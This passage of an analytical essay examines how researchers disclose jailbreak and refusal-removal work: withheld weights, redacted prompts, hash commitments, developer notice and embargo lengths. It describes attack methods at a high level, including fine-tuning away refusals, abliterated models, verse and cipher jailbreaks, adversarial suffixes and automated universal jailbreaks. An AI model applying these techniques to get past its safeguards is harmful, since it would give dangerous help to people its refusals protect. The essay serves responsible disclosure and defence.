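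The second paper's three authors all wrote *BadLlama* with one other person, so the two decisions to withhold are best counted as one team's policy rather than as independent evidence of what researchers did in 2023.

### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

OpenAI's decision about what to disclose in August 2025 was unusual because the company had found ways to misuse a model it was about to release. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained versions of gpt-oss, the company's open-weight model, to be as dangerous as they could make them. They trained one version only to stop refusing requests, and trained others to be more capable in biology or cybersecurity as well.

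The team published their evaluation results and a broad description of the training. Under the heading "Responsible disclosure", they argue that because they share only high-level details, the risk of informing adversaries doesn't outweigh the benefits of being open about the process. They then say they are not releasing the weights, but give no separate reason.

Wallace and colleagues probably withheld the finished model because its release could have saved an attacker far more than the $200 at stake in 2023, and given the same capabilities to people with no budget. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget that might reach millions of dollars. The size of the saving is uncertain because they attribute most of the improvement in biology to the model no longer refusing and to its use of a web browser. They report that removing refusal took only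 an extra stage of training with mild adjustment. This inexpensive step may therefore have produced much of the danger, and anyone with the right skills could repeat it on the public model.

The secrecy creates a problem here that it didn't in 2023. Gade and colleagues wanted to show that an attack was possible, so a weak attempt would have counted against their conclusion. OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous gpt-oss could become, and the results contributed to its decision to release the model. A weak attempt would have made the release look safer than it was. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, helped run additional tests on the modified model. Those tests can show how it performed, but not whether someone else could have trained a more dangerous one. OpenAI's team acknowledges that it may not have made the model as dangerous as possible.

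Even so, the study comes close to what Hadley asked for a year later. He writes that he knows of no major open-weight release whose developer has published a test of removing its own safeguards. gpt-oss looks like an exception, though he may have meant only tests of abliteration, and OpenAI used further training to remove refusal instead.

### Gated downloads, requests and licences

Authors can put conditions on access instead of choosing between full release and none. A gated download requires users to identify themselves or accept terms before they receive the files. How selective the gate is depends on the person or program that approves requests. With an automatic gate like Young's, even the record of who asked is useful only if people give their real names. Manual approval would be stricter, but the author would have to judge strangers' intentions, possibly for years.

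Release on request puts the same burden on authors more openly. *C-ΔΘ* promises vetting for its most sensitive files, while Lermen and colleagues offered only their harmful test questions. Their choice is better suited to release on request, because a leaked list of questions does far less damage than a leaked model. Artefacts can also become unavailable when researchers change jobs or stop answering email.

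Licences rely on the threat of legal consequences, so they have most effect on people and companies with something to lose. Young's decision to withhold the Gemma 2 edits suggests that licence terms do influence careful researchers, who were probably not a concern anyway. An anonymous user planning a crime has little reason to respect such terms. A licence may still help to get a model taken down. Hugging Face accepts notices from people who believe that content infringes their intellectual property, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* (2026), an outside organisation's record of the site's rules. If the uploader contests the notice, the complainant has 14 US business days to take legal action. Only the rights holder can use this route, and it won't help where the original licence allows modification, as many do.

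### What hosting sites require

The Hugging Face rules that ConductAtlas records mainly cover what content contains or could produce. The policy, dated April 2025 and still in place in August 2026, bans sexual material involving minors and content that breaks the law. Before uploading a model, users must take appropriate steps to minimise the risk that it could generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. ConductAtlas summarises this as a duty on all users but elsewhere labels the clause as applying to Australian users, so it may not apply everywhere. Hugging Face can remove content, disable access to it or suspend the account. ConductAtlas also quotes a ban on content that attempts to transmit or generate malicious code.

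These rules fit a model trained for a particular crime better than a general-purpose model that has merely stopped refusing. An abliterated model may write malicious code on request, but so may an ordinary model after a jailbreak. WYSU found thousands of abliterated models on Hugging Face in May 2026, so the site doesn't seem to take a model down just because its refusal behavior has been removed.

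A stricter rule would have drawbacks. WYSU cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026* as saying that hosting sites can limit access to models trained specifically for harmful purposes, but the purpose of an abliterated model is often unclear. Schwartz mentions cybersecurity research as a legitimate use, and another researcher interviewed for the WYSU story suggests that police could use such models to simulate terrorist attacks. Legitimate and malicious users would download the same file. A site could ask uploaders why they had removed refusal, but it would have trouble checking the answers.

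Hadley wants to extend duties from the sites that store models to the companies that rent out the computing power to run them. He thinks these companies are well placed to check on customers who run edited models at scale. This could work for the largest models, since most people would have to rent the hardware to run them, but it wouldn't affect small models run on a laptop.

### Reposted copies

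Gated access, vetting and licences can all fail once one recipient uploads the files elsewhere. Later users can then get the files without the author's approval, and may never see the licence. Each additional recipient raises the risk of a leak, even if nearly all of them are trustworthy. This is a serious problem for edited weights because, unlike research code, they keep working without maintenance.

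A copy can also differ from the original. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of uncensored models in cybercrime, traces how models on Hugging Face descend from one another through copying, further training, compression and merging. The researchers label a small set of models as censored or uncensored, then use these links to predict the labels of others. A hosting site could use a similar approach to look for descendants of a model it had removed, including compressed or merged versions that a search for identical files would miss. But the links come from the information attached to each model, and an uploader who wants to avoid detection can leave some of it out.

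*Badllama 3* points out that an attacker could distribute changes to a model's weights as a file of less than 100 megabytes, which other people could add to their own copy of the original model. A site that looked only for complete modified models would miss this file.

The developer of one packaged tool told NPR that he is working to keep it available in case sites such as Hugging Face take down abliterated models. Determined users would probably find the tool. Removing the models from the main sites may still be worthwhile, even though it can't recall existing copies, because it could put off casual users, who depend most on finding a finished model in an ordinary search. Someone who edits a model could more simply wait before uploading it, since they can still release it later.

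## Redacted examples and withheld prompts

Prompts and outputs are easier to release in part than code or weights, because an author can cut a sentence and leave the rest. They are also the evidence for the attack success rate, the share of a model's answers that a person or another model judged harmful. Many jailbreak papers lead with this figure. Redacting the prompts and outputs may protect the public, but readers then cannot fully check the figure.

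### What each kind of redaction hides

The mildest form of redaction is to cut an answer off after its opening words. Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, print two examples of unsafe answers that stop just as the instructions are about to begin. An attacker gains nothing from them. A reader learns that the model agreed to help, but not whether it went on to do so. A model can start with exactly the sentence the attacker wanted and then recover and continue safely, as Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*.

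Masking individual words keeps more of the evidence. In *Unvalidated Trust*, Schwarz (2025) replaced file paths, system calls and similar details with neutral placeholders wherever a model had produced something like working code, but kept the steps in order. A reader can confirm that the answer was a structured plan, but not that the missing details were correct. An expert could fill the gaps but probably didn't need the plan. Someone with moderate skill still gets an outline, but has to find the details elsewhere.

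Some authors describe prompts only by category. Bisconti and colleagues tested 20 poems on 25 models and list each poem's topic with the share of models that gave an unsafe answer. The shares range from 24% to 84%, which shows that the effect wasn't confined to one subject, but they could also help an attacker choose which subjects to try first. The list doesn't show whether the poems were equally direct, and a high rate for one topic might only mean that its poem asked for something milder.

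Withholding an attack's exact wording protects more when the wording is hard to reinvent. Nobody could guess an adversarial suffix like the one Arditi and colleagues printed, because a computer has to search for it. According to Beyer and colleagues, one well-known search method, at its default settings, runs the model 256,000 times for each prompt. An attacker who has the finished string can skip that search.

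The poems are a different case because the attack is an idea in ordinary language. Bisconti and colleagues rewrote harmful requests as verse, but instead of those poems they print a harmless one about a baker and a layered cake. The paper's title already reveals the idea. *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (2025), a follow-up on Portuguese verse, repeats a newspaper's description of the attack as open "to any user capable of writing simple verses". Withholding the 20 poems keeps tested examples from people who would only copy and paste, but it does little to stop anyone willing to write their own.

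Finally, an author can redact the public version and offer the full material on request. Recipients can then verify almost everything, but an attacker could get the material by deceiving the author or finding a leaked copy, and then reuse almost all of it.

### Withholding prompts but releasing the attacker

In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) used one language model to attack three others. The attacker held 15 conversations of up to ten rounds with Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, trying to get each to meet five harmful objectives. After each round, the same three models scored the answer from 1 (flat refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Four of the 15 conversations ended in a jailbreak, three of them in the first round.

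Owiredu-Ashley withholds the exact prompts and the descriptions of two objectives, one involving malicious code and one involving privacy, and argues that the exact wording would help attackers more than it would help research. The paper names the general framings that worked, which Owiredu-Ashley considers already well documented, and gives the same reason for not notifying the three companies. Researchers who want to replicate the study can ask for the full artefacts. Summaries of the two withheld objectives are available to "verified AI safety researchers", but Owiredu-Ashley doesn't explain what counts as verification.

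The released material includes the code, the conversation logs, the scores, the judges' reasoning and, according to the paper's list of contributions, the attacker model. Releasing the model seems inconsistent with withholding the prompts, which would protect more if the model were also private. Owiredu-Ashley trained the attacker on more than 10,000 examples because an ordinary model, GPT-4, had refused about 85% of requests to write attacks. Anyone with the hardware to run the trained model could produce new attack prompts indefinitely, which seems more useful than the handful that succeeded here.

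It is also unclear whether the logs include the models' answers. Owiredu-Ashley lists the logs among the released artefacts but writes in the ethics section that the generated content was not distributed. If they don't include the answers, readers can see why a judge gave an answer a score of 5 but can't read the answer itself.

The small number of trials limits the study more than the missing prompts do. Each model faced each objective only once. By the standard formula that Beyer and colleagues recommend for such figures, four successes in 15 attempts are compatible with a true rate from about 8% to 55%. Owiredu-Ashley acknowledges this and warns against treating the results as stable properties of any model. With the prompts, other researchers could test whether those four attacks still work, but the overall rate would be just as uncertain.

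### A public set and a restricted set

Schwarz's study covers 41 patterns of risk in systems built around language models. Schwarz tested most of them in August and September 2025 on three commercial models and one that ran offline. The study divides its artefacts more formally, into a public set containing the test protocol, sanitised prompts, scoring rules, summary figures and notes on what Schwarz redacted, and a restricted set containing full transcripts.

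Schwarz lets peer reviewers, editors and affected developers receive the restricted set in confidence, but doesn't authorise them to pass it on and doesn't advertise access for anyone else. These terms are clearer than ADVERSA's and easier to apply, because the author doesn't have to judge whether a stranger is a genuine researcher. They also exclude rival research groups, who have the strongest motive to look for mistakes.

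The redaction notes are a small addition that other authors could copy immediately. A reader who knows that the author removed file paths, for instance, can judge what a masked example still supports. Without such notes, the reader may not know that anything is missing.

Schwarz also writes that a cryptographic commitment to the restricted archive "can be provided" to reviewers and affected developers. The commitment would let them confirm that they all received the same unmodified data, without anyone publishing that data.

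### How a cryptographic commitment works

Suppose a researcher tests a chatbot on 200 riddles and wants to keep the riddles private so that no company can train a model on them. She saves the riddles, the chatbot's answers and her scores in one file, and adds a long random string at the end. She then runs the file through a hash function, a public formula that turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a hash of 64 characters. She prints the full hash in her paper and keeps the file.

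A year later, a reviewer doubts her results. She sends him the file, and he runs it through the same formula. If his 64 characters match the ones in the paper, he has the same file she had when she published. If she had corrected even one wrong answer since then, his hash would be completely different. She couldn't have swapped in a different file with the same hash, because nobody knows a practical way to make one.

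The hash doesn't reveal the riddles, since nobody can feasibly work backwards from it to the file. Without the random string, someone could hash a guess at the file's contents and see whether it matched. With the string included, they would have to guess that correctly too. This protection matters more for a single short prompt than for 200 riddles.

A match proves only that the file hasn't changed since the hash was published. The researcher could have invented the answers beforehand, or left out every riddle that gave an unwelcome result. She could have published hashes of several versions in different places and later revealed whichever suited her. She can also refuse to release the file, and the hash can't show whether the chatbot would give the same answers today.

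Schwarz's commitment would be worth more if she printed the hash in the paper instead of sending it privately to selected people, because it would then fix the contents from that day for every reader, at no extra risk. An author can also hash each transcript separately, with its own random string, and later reveal one disputed transcript while keeping the others private. With a single hash for the whole archive, a reviewer needs the whole archive to check any transcript.

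### The case for open artefacts

Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) took the opposite approach in *JailbreakBench* by creating an open archive of attacks. For each attack, it holds the prompts, the model's responses, a verdict on each response and the settings used. They said many jailbreak papers couldn't be reproduced because researchers had withheld their prompts, kept their code closed or tested services that kept changing. Some public collections of prompts had also gone offline. The archive began with four attack methods and 100 harmful requests, and anyone could submit more.

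Chao and colleagues gave three reasons for thinking it was safe to publish their artefacts. The code for most attacks was already public, so malicious users could generate prompts themselves. Most of the information in the answers was available through a search engine. Developers also need examples of successful jailbreaks, because training on them is a promising way to make models more resistant. Chao and colleagues shared their artefacts and results with leading AI companies before publishing.

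The first reason doesn't account for how little effort it takes to paste in an archived prompt. The second was easier to defend in 2024 than it is now, because a recent model can help carry out a cyberattack, while a search engine can find a page about one. Training on examples is the best of the three reasons, although the companies that had already received the artefacts didn't need them to be public. Publication mainly helps defenders without private access, including academics and small developers.

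One of the benchmark's results suggests that a famous prompt can stop working. The most popular template from a public collection succeeded on 90% of requests to Vicuna, an open model, but on none of the requests to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Chao and colleagues think OpenAI had probably patched its models against the template because it was so popular. The template also failed completely on Llama 2, another open model, so general safety training may explain some of the failures.

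Early users of the benchmark seem to have wanted the harmful requests more than the attacks. Two months after the preliminary release, Chao and colleagues cited two papers that used the jailbreak artefacts and six that used the dataset of requests, including work by Arditi and colleagues. The period is short and the count is small, but if the pattern held, much of the scientific benefit came from the requests, which are the less sensitive material. The requests can also help people develop attacks. Owiredu-Ashley later used them, along with other sources, to train ADVERSA's attacker.

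### What redaction costs other researchers

A success rate depends heavily on who or what judges whether an answer is harmful. Chao and colleagues compared six automatic judges with human experts on 300 examples. A judge that searched for set phrases agreed with the experts 56% of the time, and the best one agreed 90.7% of the time. Beyer and colleagues ran two widely used judges over more than five million answers and found differences of up to 25% for particular attacks. If authors publish the answers as well as the rate, another group can apply a different judge and check whether the conclusion holds without rerunning the experiment.

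Readers can find an error in the poetry paper from its summary figures, without seeing any of the poems. Bisconti and colleagues write that Anthropic's Claude models gave unsafe answers 45% to 55% of the time, but their table shows 10% to 45%. The table's rows average to the overall figure of 62%, so the mistake is probably in the text.

The 62% may include answers that contain nothing useful to an attacker, because the team's rules count an answer as unsafe if the model engages compliantly with a harmful request. Readers would need to see the answers to know how many. Bisconti and colleagues chose open-weight models as judges so that outsiders could audit the scoring, but auditors would need the answers too.

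Readers also need to know how authors chose their prompts. Beyer and colleagues note that some evaluations use as few as 40, often with little or no explanation of the selection. Bisconti and colleagues wrote 20 poems by hand and had a model turn 1,200 prompts from a standard safety benchmark into verse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave unsafe answers to 45% of the handwritten poems but to only about 10% of the converted prompts. The two sets cover different topics, so the comparison is loose, but the handwritten poems, which readers can't see, seem to have been far more effective against some models. Another team would also struggle to recreate the converted set exactly, because the converting model used five of the withheld poems as style examples.

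Publishing every prompt would not guarantee that others could reproduce a result. *Chasing Shadows*, which Evertz, Risse and colleagues presented at a security conference in February 2026, reviewed 72 peer-reviewed papers from 2023 and 2024 on language models and security. Fifty-three didn't identify the model precisely enough for anyone to repeat the work, and none of the 53 discussed the problem. When Evertz and colleagues tried 16 types of attack on different versions of the same OpenAI models, the success rates varied, most of all for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Beyer and colleagues found that reasonable differences in set-up moved one attack's success rate on an open model between 71% and 85%.

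Redaction makes this problem worse. If a second team fails to repeat a result and knows neither the original prompts nor the exact model version, it can't tell whether the original claim was wrong, the developer changed the model, or its own prompts were weaker. Evertz and colleagues didn't count redaction among their nine pitfalls, so their study doesn't measure how often this happens. The model version, test dates, settings and instructions to the judge are of almost no use to an attacker, and authors who withhold their prompts have even more reason to report these details in full.

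Researchers can sometimes design tests that leave less to withhold. Evertz and colleagues gave each model a secret key, told it to keep the key confidential, and counted an attack as successful if the key appeared in the answer. Researchers can safely publish a leaked key, and a simple program can detect it, which avoids disputes over how to judge the answers. The attack prompts may still be sensitive. A model might also leak an invented key more readily than instructions for a weapon, so such tests can't replace every test that uses harmful requests.

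### Whether trusted reviewers are enough

One reply to these objections is that a few trusted reviewers can examine the restricted material and vouch for it, as they can with code. They could check whether the supposedly harmful answers were harmful, whether the authors had chosen their prompts fairly, and whether the figures matched the transcripts. If the authors had published a commitment with the paper, the reviewers would also know that nobody had changed the file since.

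This reply is convincing as far as checking the scoring goes. Beyer and colleagues suggest that researchers who propose new attacks check around 100 answers by hand, which they call a manageable amount of work. An outside reviewer could do the same with a random sample, and the paper could include the number of disagreements. Readers would learn a good deal from that number, and publishing it would not help attackers.

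Reviewers can do less about replication. They can read old transcripts, but the hosted model that produced them may have changed or disappeared, and they may lack the time or money to rerun the experiments. If they find a problem, confidentiality may prevent them from publishing the passage that proves it. A reader who thinks of a new objection two years later may have no one to ask. ADVERSA's looser offer is better in this respect because researchers can request the material after publication, though the author must agree to share it.

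Newspapers covered the poetry paper while it was still a preprint, before any journal or conference had reviewed it. A promise to show restricted files to peer reviewers doesn't help people who hear about a result at that stage. Authors who expect attention could arrange the outside check before posting the preprint, much as OpenAI had SecureBio help test its modified version of gpt-oss.

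## Advance notice to developers and delayed publication

Researchers who find a jailbreak must decide whether to warn developers and how long to wait before publishing. Zou and colleagues shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing their work on adversarial suffixes in July 2023. Anthropic briefed other developers in confidence before it published its "many-shot" jailbreak, which exploits very long prompts, in April 2024. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* proposed that developers routinely tell each other about significant risks and the measures that reduce them.

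### Whom researchers tell

The choice to notify the developer before publication is easy when a flaw concerns one hosted model. *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026) describes an attack on GPT-5.4, and OpenAI received the technical details, results and prompt templates before the paper was published.

Advance notice is harder to give when the weakness comes from a design that several companies use. *OTTER* (2026) attributes a jailbreak to the way moderation filters and a model's own refusal respond to the same surface features of a prompt. The researchers notified OpenAI and described the flaw as architectural, not a specific bug. If they are right, other companies with similar filters may have the same weakness, and would learn of it from the paper unless OpenAI passed on the warning.

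*Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* (2026) notified OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic on 21 January 2026. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its flagship models, while the other three companies keep theirs private. A warning could therefore help DeepSeek protect its own service, but not the copies that people had already downloaded.

A flaw can sometimes put people other than developers at risk. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) covers a flaw in hosted services, rather than a jailbreak, that let outsiders recover reasoning the services were meant to hide. The researchers found 182 passwords, keys and other credentials and 367 pieces of personal information in public datasets. They told Microsoft and Hugging Face as well as the model providers, so that the dataset platforms could also reduce the risk to the people affected.

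### What happened to the reports

*Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (Rivasseau, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what happened after a jailbreak was reported to developers. The jailbreak hides harmful requests in a cipher, and it worked to varying degrees on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

Rivasseau wrote to Anthropic's user-safety address in April 2026 and again on 20 May, but received no meaningful feedback. Rivasseau found no other reporting route, so took email addresses from Anthropic's research papers and wrote to individual researchers. One answered, received a detailed report and promised to share it with the relevant teams.

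Rivasseau submitted a report through OpenAI's content form on 20 May, and OpenAI replied within days. Rivasseau then sent a full transcript of the attack on GPT-5.5, and support staff passed the findings on. Google received two reports with screenshots on the same day through Gemini's feedback tool and didn't reply. The case shows that a lot can depend on finding the right form or person. It isn't a fair ranking of the companies, because Rivasseau used different channels and one case can't show how each company usually behaves.

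By 5 June, the Gemini model had begun giving shorter and less detailed harmful answers. On 9 June, twenty days after the second report, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which doesn't let users switch off its reasoning. Rivasseau had told the Anthropic researcher that keeping reasoning on was the easiest way to block the attack, and hopes the report influenced the decision, but acknowledges that developers were already moving in that direction. Twenty days is enough time to change a setting, but Anthropic could easily have made the decision earlier for other reasons.

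The paper was published in September, but Rivasseau is still withholding the code until fixes have made it useless. Because the paper describes the attack's main stages, the months of delay before publication probably protected users more than withholding the code does now.

Other companies have also failed to respond. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Barton-Cooper sent xAI a universal jailbreak in October 2025, with screenshots and redacted evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon. He used the company's address for reporting problems with its models and got only an automated reply. When they wrote about this ten months later, they revealed that the jailbreak existed but didn't explain how it worked.

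A later report on the reasoning traces seems to have achieved more than the first. Another researcher, Green, had reported the underlying flaw in May 2026, but according to Green, the providers didn't acknowledge any security implications. After the later team sent its report, every model provider acknowledged receipt and the attack stopped working. The team's evidence that real credentials were at risk may have persuaded the providers to act, but they may also have been working on the problem since May.

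### How long researchers waited

| Case | Recipients | Notice given | Publication | Approximate wait | What ended the wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barton-Cooper and Gleave | xAI | October 2025 | August 2026, without the method | 10 months | No fix or deadline reported |
| Owiredu-Ashley | None | None | March 2026 | None | Not applicable |
| *Involuntary In-Context Learning* | OpenAI | Before publication | April 2026 | Unknown | Unclear |
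| *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* | OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek, Anthropic | 21 January 2026 | June 2026 | 4 to 5 months | Unclear; process still open at submission |
| *OTTER* | OpenAI | Before submission | June 2026 | Unknown | Unclear |
| *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026) | Three software teams | 6 July 2026 | July 2026; full details due 4 October | Under a month for the preprint, 90 days for details | Deadline, for the details |
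| *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* | Model providers, Microsoft, Hugging Face | May 2026 by Green; later report undated | August 2026 | 3 months from Green's report | Apparently a fix |
| Rivasseau | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | April and 20 May 2026 | September 2026 | 5 months for Anthropic, 4 for the others | Unclear; fixes unconfirmed |
| Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* | Developers of open-weight models | 14 days' notice | October 2026 | 14 days | Set notice period |
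| Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *REPRO* | None | None | October 2026 | None | Not applicable |

The reasoning-trace case, which wasn't about a jailbreak, has the clearest sign of a fix before publication. When researchers reported jailbreaks to hosted-model developers, there was no confirmed fix and no agreed end date for the delay before publication. Some of those developers may have fixed the problem without telling anyone.

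The academic calendar may have influenced some of the waits. Two of the June papers report that developers received notice before submission. Conferences and journals set submission dates without regard to how long a repair takes, so a developer notified before submission could have months to respond or only a few days. Submission doesn't itself make a paper public, so the developer has some extra time during review. The researchers don't give a conference date as the reason for publishing in any of the cases.

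*Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* concerns ordinary software flaws in systems that let AI agents make purchases. The researchers notified three teams and set a 90-day embargo on the same day. They published a preprint that month but withheld the exact code locations and working exploits. Google's reward programme declined the reports about Google's software, so the researchers filed security advisories separately. The other two teams hadn't responded when the preprint appeared. Because the embargo had a fixed length, the researchers didn't need any of the teams to agree on when to release the full details.

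Maple and colleagues used notice for a different purpose, which was to let developers point out mistakes in the results. Their benchmark compares how eight open-weight models respond to known jailbreaks. The notice period of fourteen days would be very little time to retrain a model, but it is enough to read the results and object to an error. A developer could prevent publication only if a licence or terms of use prohibited benchmarking, and none did. The team also withheld the attack prompts and each model's results for individual categories of harm. Under a rule the team had adopted, such detailed results need reliable margins of error, which its automated scoring couldn't yet provide.

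### Reports from government testers

Testers who work with a company before it releases a model already have a way to report flaws, and the company can fix those flaws before the public can attack the model. Anthropic gave two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), access to early versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, a system for detecting and blocking jailbreaks. The testers found weaknesses before and after release, and Anthropic used their findings to strengthen the system.

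In *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Xander Davies says his team spent two years working with most of the leading laboratories, including OpenAI on GPT-5. The company gets early warning of weaknesses, and the testers get better access. Outside readers know less about how the arrangement worked, because they usually learn of a weakness only when the company or the government chooses to reveal it.

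UK AISI did announce one such finding in a post on 17 February 2026. It had developed Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated way to produce universal jailbreaks, which it believed was the first automated attack to succeed against Anthropic's classifiers. Human testers had previously spent more than 3,700 hours on those classifiers and found only one fully successful attack. Boundary Point Jailbreaking also defeated OpenAI's input filter for GPT-5.

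UK AISI described the announcement as part of its responsible disclosure process and said the finding had implications beyond AI developers. It disclosed which defences had failed and that an attacker would need to observe whether the system blocked each input. This told customers and policymakers that the strongest filters had a weakness, without supplying a working prompt. Rivasseau says the method requires privileged testing access, which would reduce the immediate danger. AISI describes the setting as fully "black-box", meaning the attacker can't see inside the system. Both could be right if a company would normally suspend an account that sent so many suspicious requests.

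UK AISI has also published figures on how much effort jailbreaks take. For certain types of harmful request, it found a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart. Such figures can be published immediately because they show how well safeguards are holding up and give an attacker very little to copy.

### Reasons for giving no notice

Owiredu-Ashley didn't notify the companies in the ADVERSA study because the successful framings were familiar and revealed no new technical flaw. This is reasonable for such a small study, since a company may learn little from another example of a technique it already tests. But if the exact prompts were useful enough to withhold from the public, the companies could probably have used them to check their filters, and sending them privately would have taken little effort.

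The same defence is weaker for *REPRO*. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested 36 models from 11 families with an automated system that combines and revises jailbreak prompts. They report success on every target, but the search ran until its own judge accepted an answer, so the judge's mistakes could have inflated the result. They say that they did not notify the companies, and they give three reasons.

They first point out that the harmful requests came from public benchmarks that the companies already use. This shows that the companies knew about the requests, but not that they knew which prompts would now get their models to answer them. A developer whose model has passed a benchmark can still benefit from hearing about a new method that makes it fail.

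The second reason is that the attack strategies came from published research. But Alotaibi and Ahmed report that their system frequently discovered combinations that weren't in its starting library, and that these combinations create new weaknesses that are hard to predict from the separate techniques. Prior publication of the strategies is therefore weak evidence that a developer knows about the finished attack.

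Alotaibi and Ahmed's third reason is that they didn't release the full collection of successful attacks. Withholding it protects the public to some extent, although they released the code, and anyone with a suitable graphics card could use it to generate more attacks. Protecting the public is no reason to keep the collection from the companies, which could use it to repair their models. Alotaibi and Ahmed offer it to any affected company that asks, along with model versions, test dates and settings. The offer is useful, but only companies that have heard about the paper can ask.

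They say that in future they intend to notify developers before submission when their results include previously unreported attack structures. Based on their description of the new combinations, this paper may already include such structures.

Another possible reason not to notify developers is that no company can fix the problem. *Involuntary In-Context Learning* makes a related argument, that hiding the method gives little protection because anyone who can write a prompt can use it. Its team notified OpenAI anyway, as did the *OTTER* team after calling the flaw they found architectural. Both teams were right, because a developer who can't remove the cause may still be able to block the attack. Rivasseau, for example, thought it unrealistic to train a filter on every possible cipher but could still recommend a simple change that would stop the current version of the attack.

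Developers largely cannot fix copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, which may explain why so few papers on refusal internals report notifying them. Notice is likely to achieve less in these cases, but a short email may still be worthwhile because the developer may be about to release another model with the same weakness.

### What delay can do for open weights

A 90-day delay in publishing a jailbreak only postpones the harm from downloaded models, because someone who wants to misuse a model won't install a fix. The jailbreak will still work on their copy after the delay, and they may find it elsewhere sooner.

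Rivasseau's strongest results were on Claude Sonnet 4, a hosted model that Anthropic had already marked for retirement. Once a company switches off a hosted model, a jailbreak that worked only on that model is mostly of historical interest, even if nobody ever fixed the vulnerability. People can keep a downloaded model, however, for as long as they have somewhere to store it.

Delay can still help with an open model in three situations. The developer may be training a successor and have time to change it. A company that hosts the model can add a filter to its service. Maple and colleagues, for example, chose models available through Together AI, which hosts them for customers. Finally, an organisation using the model for ordinary purposes such as customer service may want time to install an update or restrict what its users can submit.

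These benefits depend on somebody using the delay to fix the flaw. If a developer plans to release a model in three weeks, a three-week delay could give it time to keep the same flaw out of another set of permanent weights. If nobody is working on a repair or a new release, a longer wait mainly keeps defenders and other researchers uninformed.

If a method works on both open and hosted models, the researcher can wait for companies to protect their hosted services and then decide separately whether an open-weight developer needs extra time to prepare a successor model. Downloaded copies of an open model can't be recalled, so waiting until every copy is safe would mean never publishing. Maple and colleagues treated every release decision as irreversible because published results can't be recalled either. In their view, a researcher should ask whether a release merely documents a weakness or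 substantially reduces the work needed to exploit it.

### Shorter deadlines for software flaws

Software researchers are shortening their disclosure deadlines because AI now helps people find flaws faster. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* followed the usual 90-day industry limit for flaws that its models find in other people's software. Infosecurity Magazine reports that from January 2027, vendors will have 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 days for others. Anthropic will keep its seven-day limit for flaws that attackers are already exploiting.

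The company says it based its earlier policy on the assumptions that repairs happened at human speed and that nobody else was likely to find the same flaw soon. It no longer believes either. If one model can find a bug, another increasingly can too, so a long embargo may leave users exposed to an attacker who has also found it.

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for serious software flaws, is also shortening its deadline, but more slowly. The limit will fall from 90 days to 60 in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. Project Zero applies the same limit to every flaw, arguing that severity doesn't affect how likely attackers are to find a bug. Anthropic gives the most serious flaws the shortest deadline, which makes sense if the aim is to reduce the harm done when someone else finds the flaw, rather than the chance that someone will.

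As of 2 November 2026, Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, or about 12%. Some of the remaining reports may have been very recent, and maintainers may have fixed others without telling the company. Even so, the gap suggests that many projects are struggling to fix vulnerabilities as quickly as they are reported. Anthropic accepts that shorter deadlines may add to the pressure on maintainers, and says it will continue to send guidance with each report and a patch or other remedy where possible.

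### Whether a 30-day limit suits jailbreaks

The argument about independent discovery applies well to jailbreaks. People can test hosted models through an ordinary chat window, and many successful attacks combine familiar ideas. In the runs for which Alotaibi and Ahmed kept detailed records, the median attack needed only 24 queries to the target model. AISI's automated method is further evidence that finding jailbreaks no longer depends entirely on patient human experts. If a researcher keeps a jailbreak secret for a year, someone else will probably find a similar one.

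The argument about repair is less convincing. A developer might add a filter or disable a risky setting within 30 days, but retraining a model could take longer, and a rushed filter might block harmless requests. Anthropic's new policy allows a different timetable when software is hard to update or a repair requires changes to a technical standard. A jailbreak that requires retraining seems closer to those exceptions than to an ordinary bug.

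Publishing a software flaw after the vendor misses a deadline sometimes lets customers protect themselves by switching off the faulty feature or restricting access to it. The possible victims of a jailbreak usually have no comparable defense. An attacker may use the model against someone who has never used it, and knowing the prompt won't protect that person.

One solution is to announce a jailbreak before publishing the prompt. A researcher could give the developer of a hosted model 30 days' notice, then announce that a serious jailbreak exists, which models it affects and whether the developer has responded. The prompt could stay private until the developer has fixed the model or an independent reviewer decides that secrecy no longer helps. This would put some pressure on a company that ignores reports, without giving attackers a working prompt. Even a brief announcement could give away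 a very simple attack, so the researcher might sometimes have to leave out the technique's name as well.

Thirty days may be too long to wait when people are already sharing a dangerous jailbreak. In that case, the developer should act immediately, and delaying publication mainly keeps other companies from checking their own models. For an open-weight model with no new release planned, a 30-day delay may achieve almost nothing. A 30-day limit therefore works better as a deadline for the researcher to reconsider than as an automatic date for releasing everything.

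Anthropic's policy covers flaws that the company reports to others, and generally not flaws that outsiders report to it. From January, if a software maintainer hasn't answered within 15 days, Anthropic will aim to take the problem to an outside coordinator. Rivasseau had waited at least 20 days before sending Anthropic a second email, and then had to search research papers for someone who might reply.

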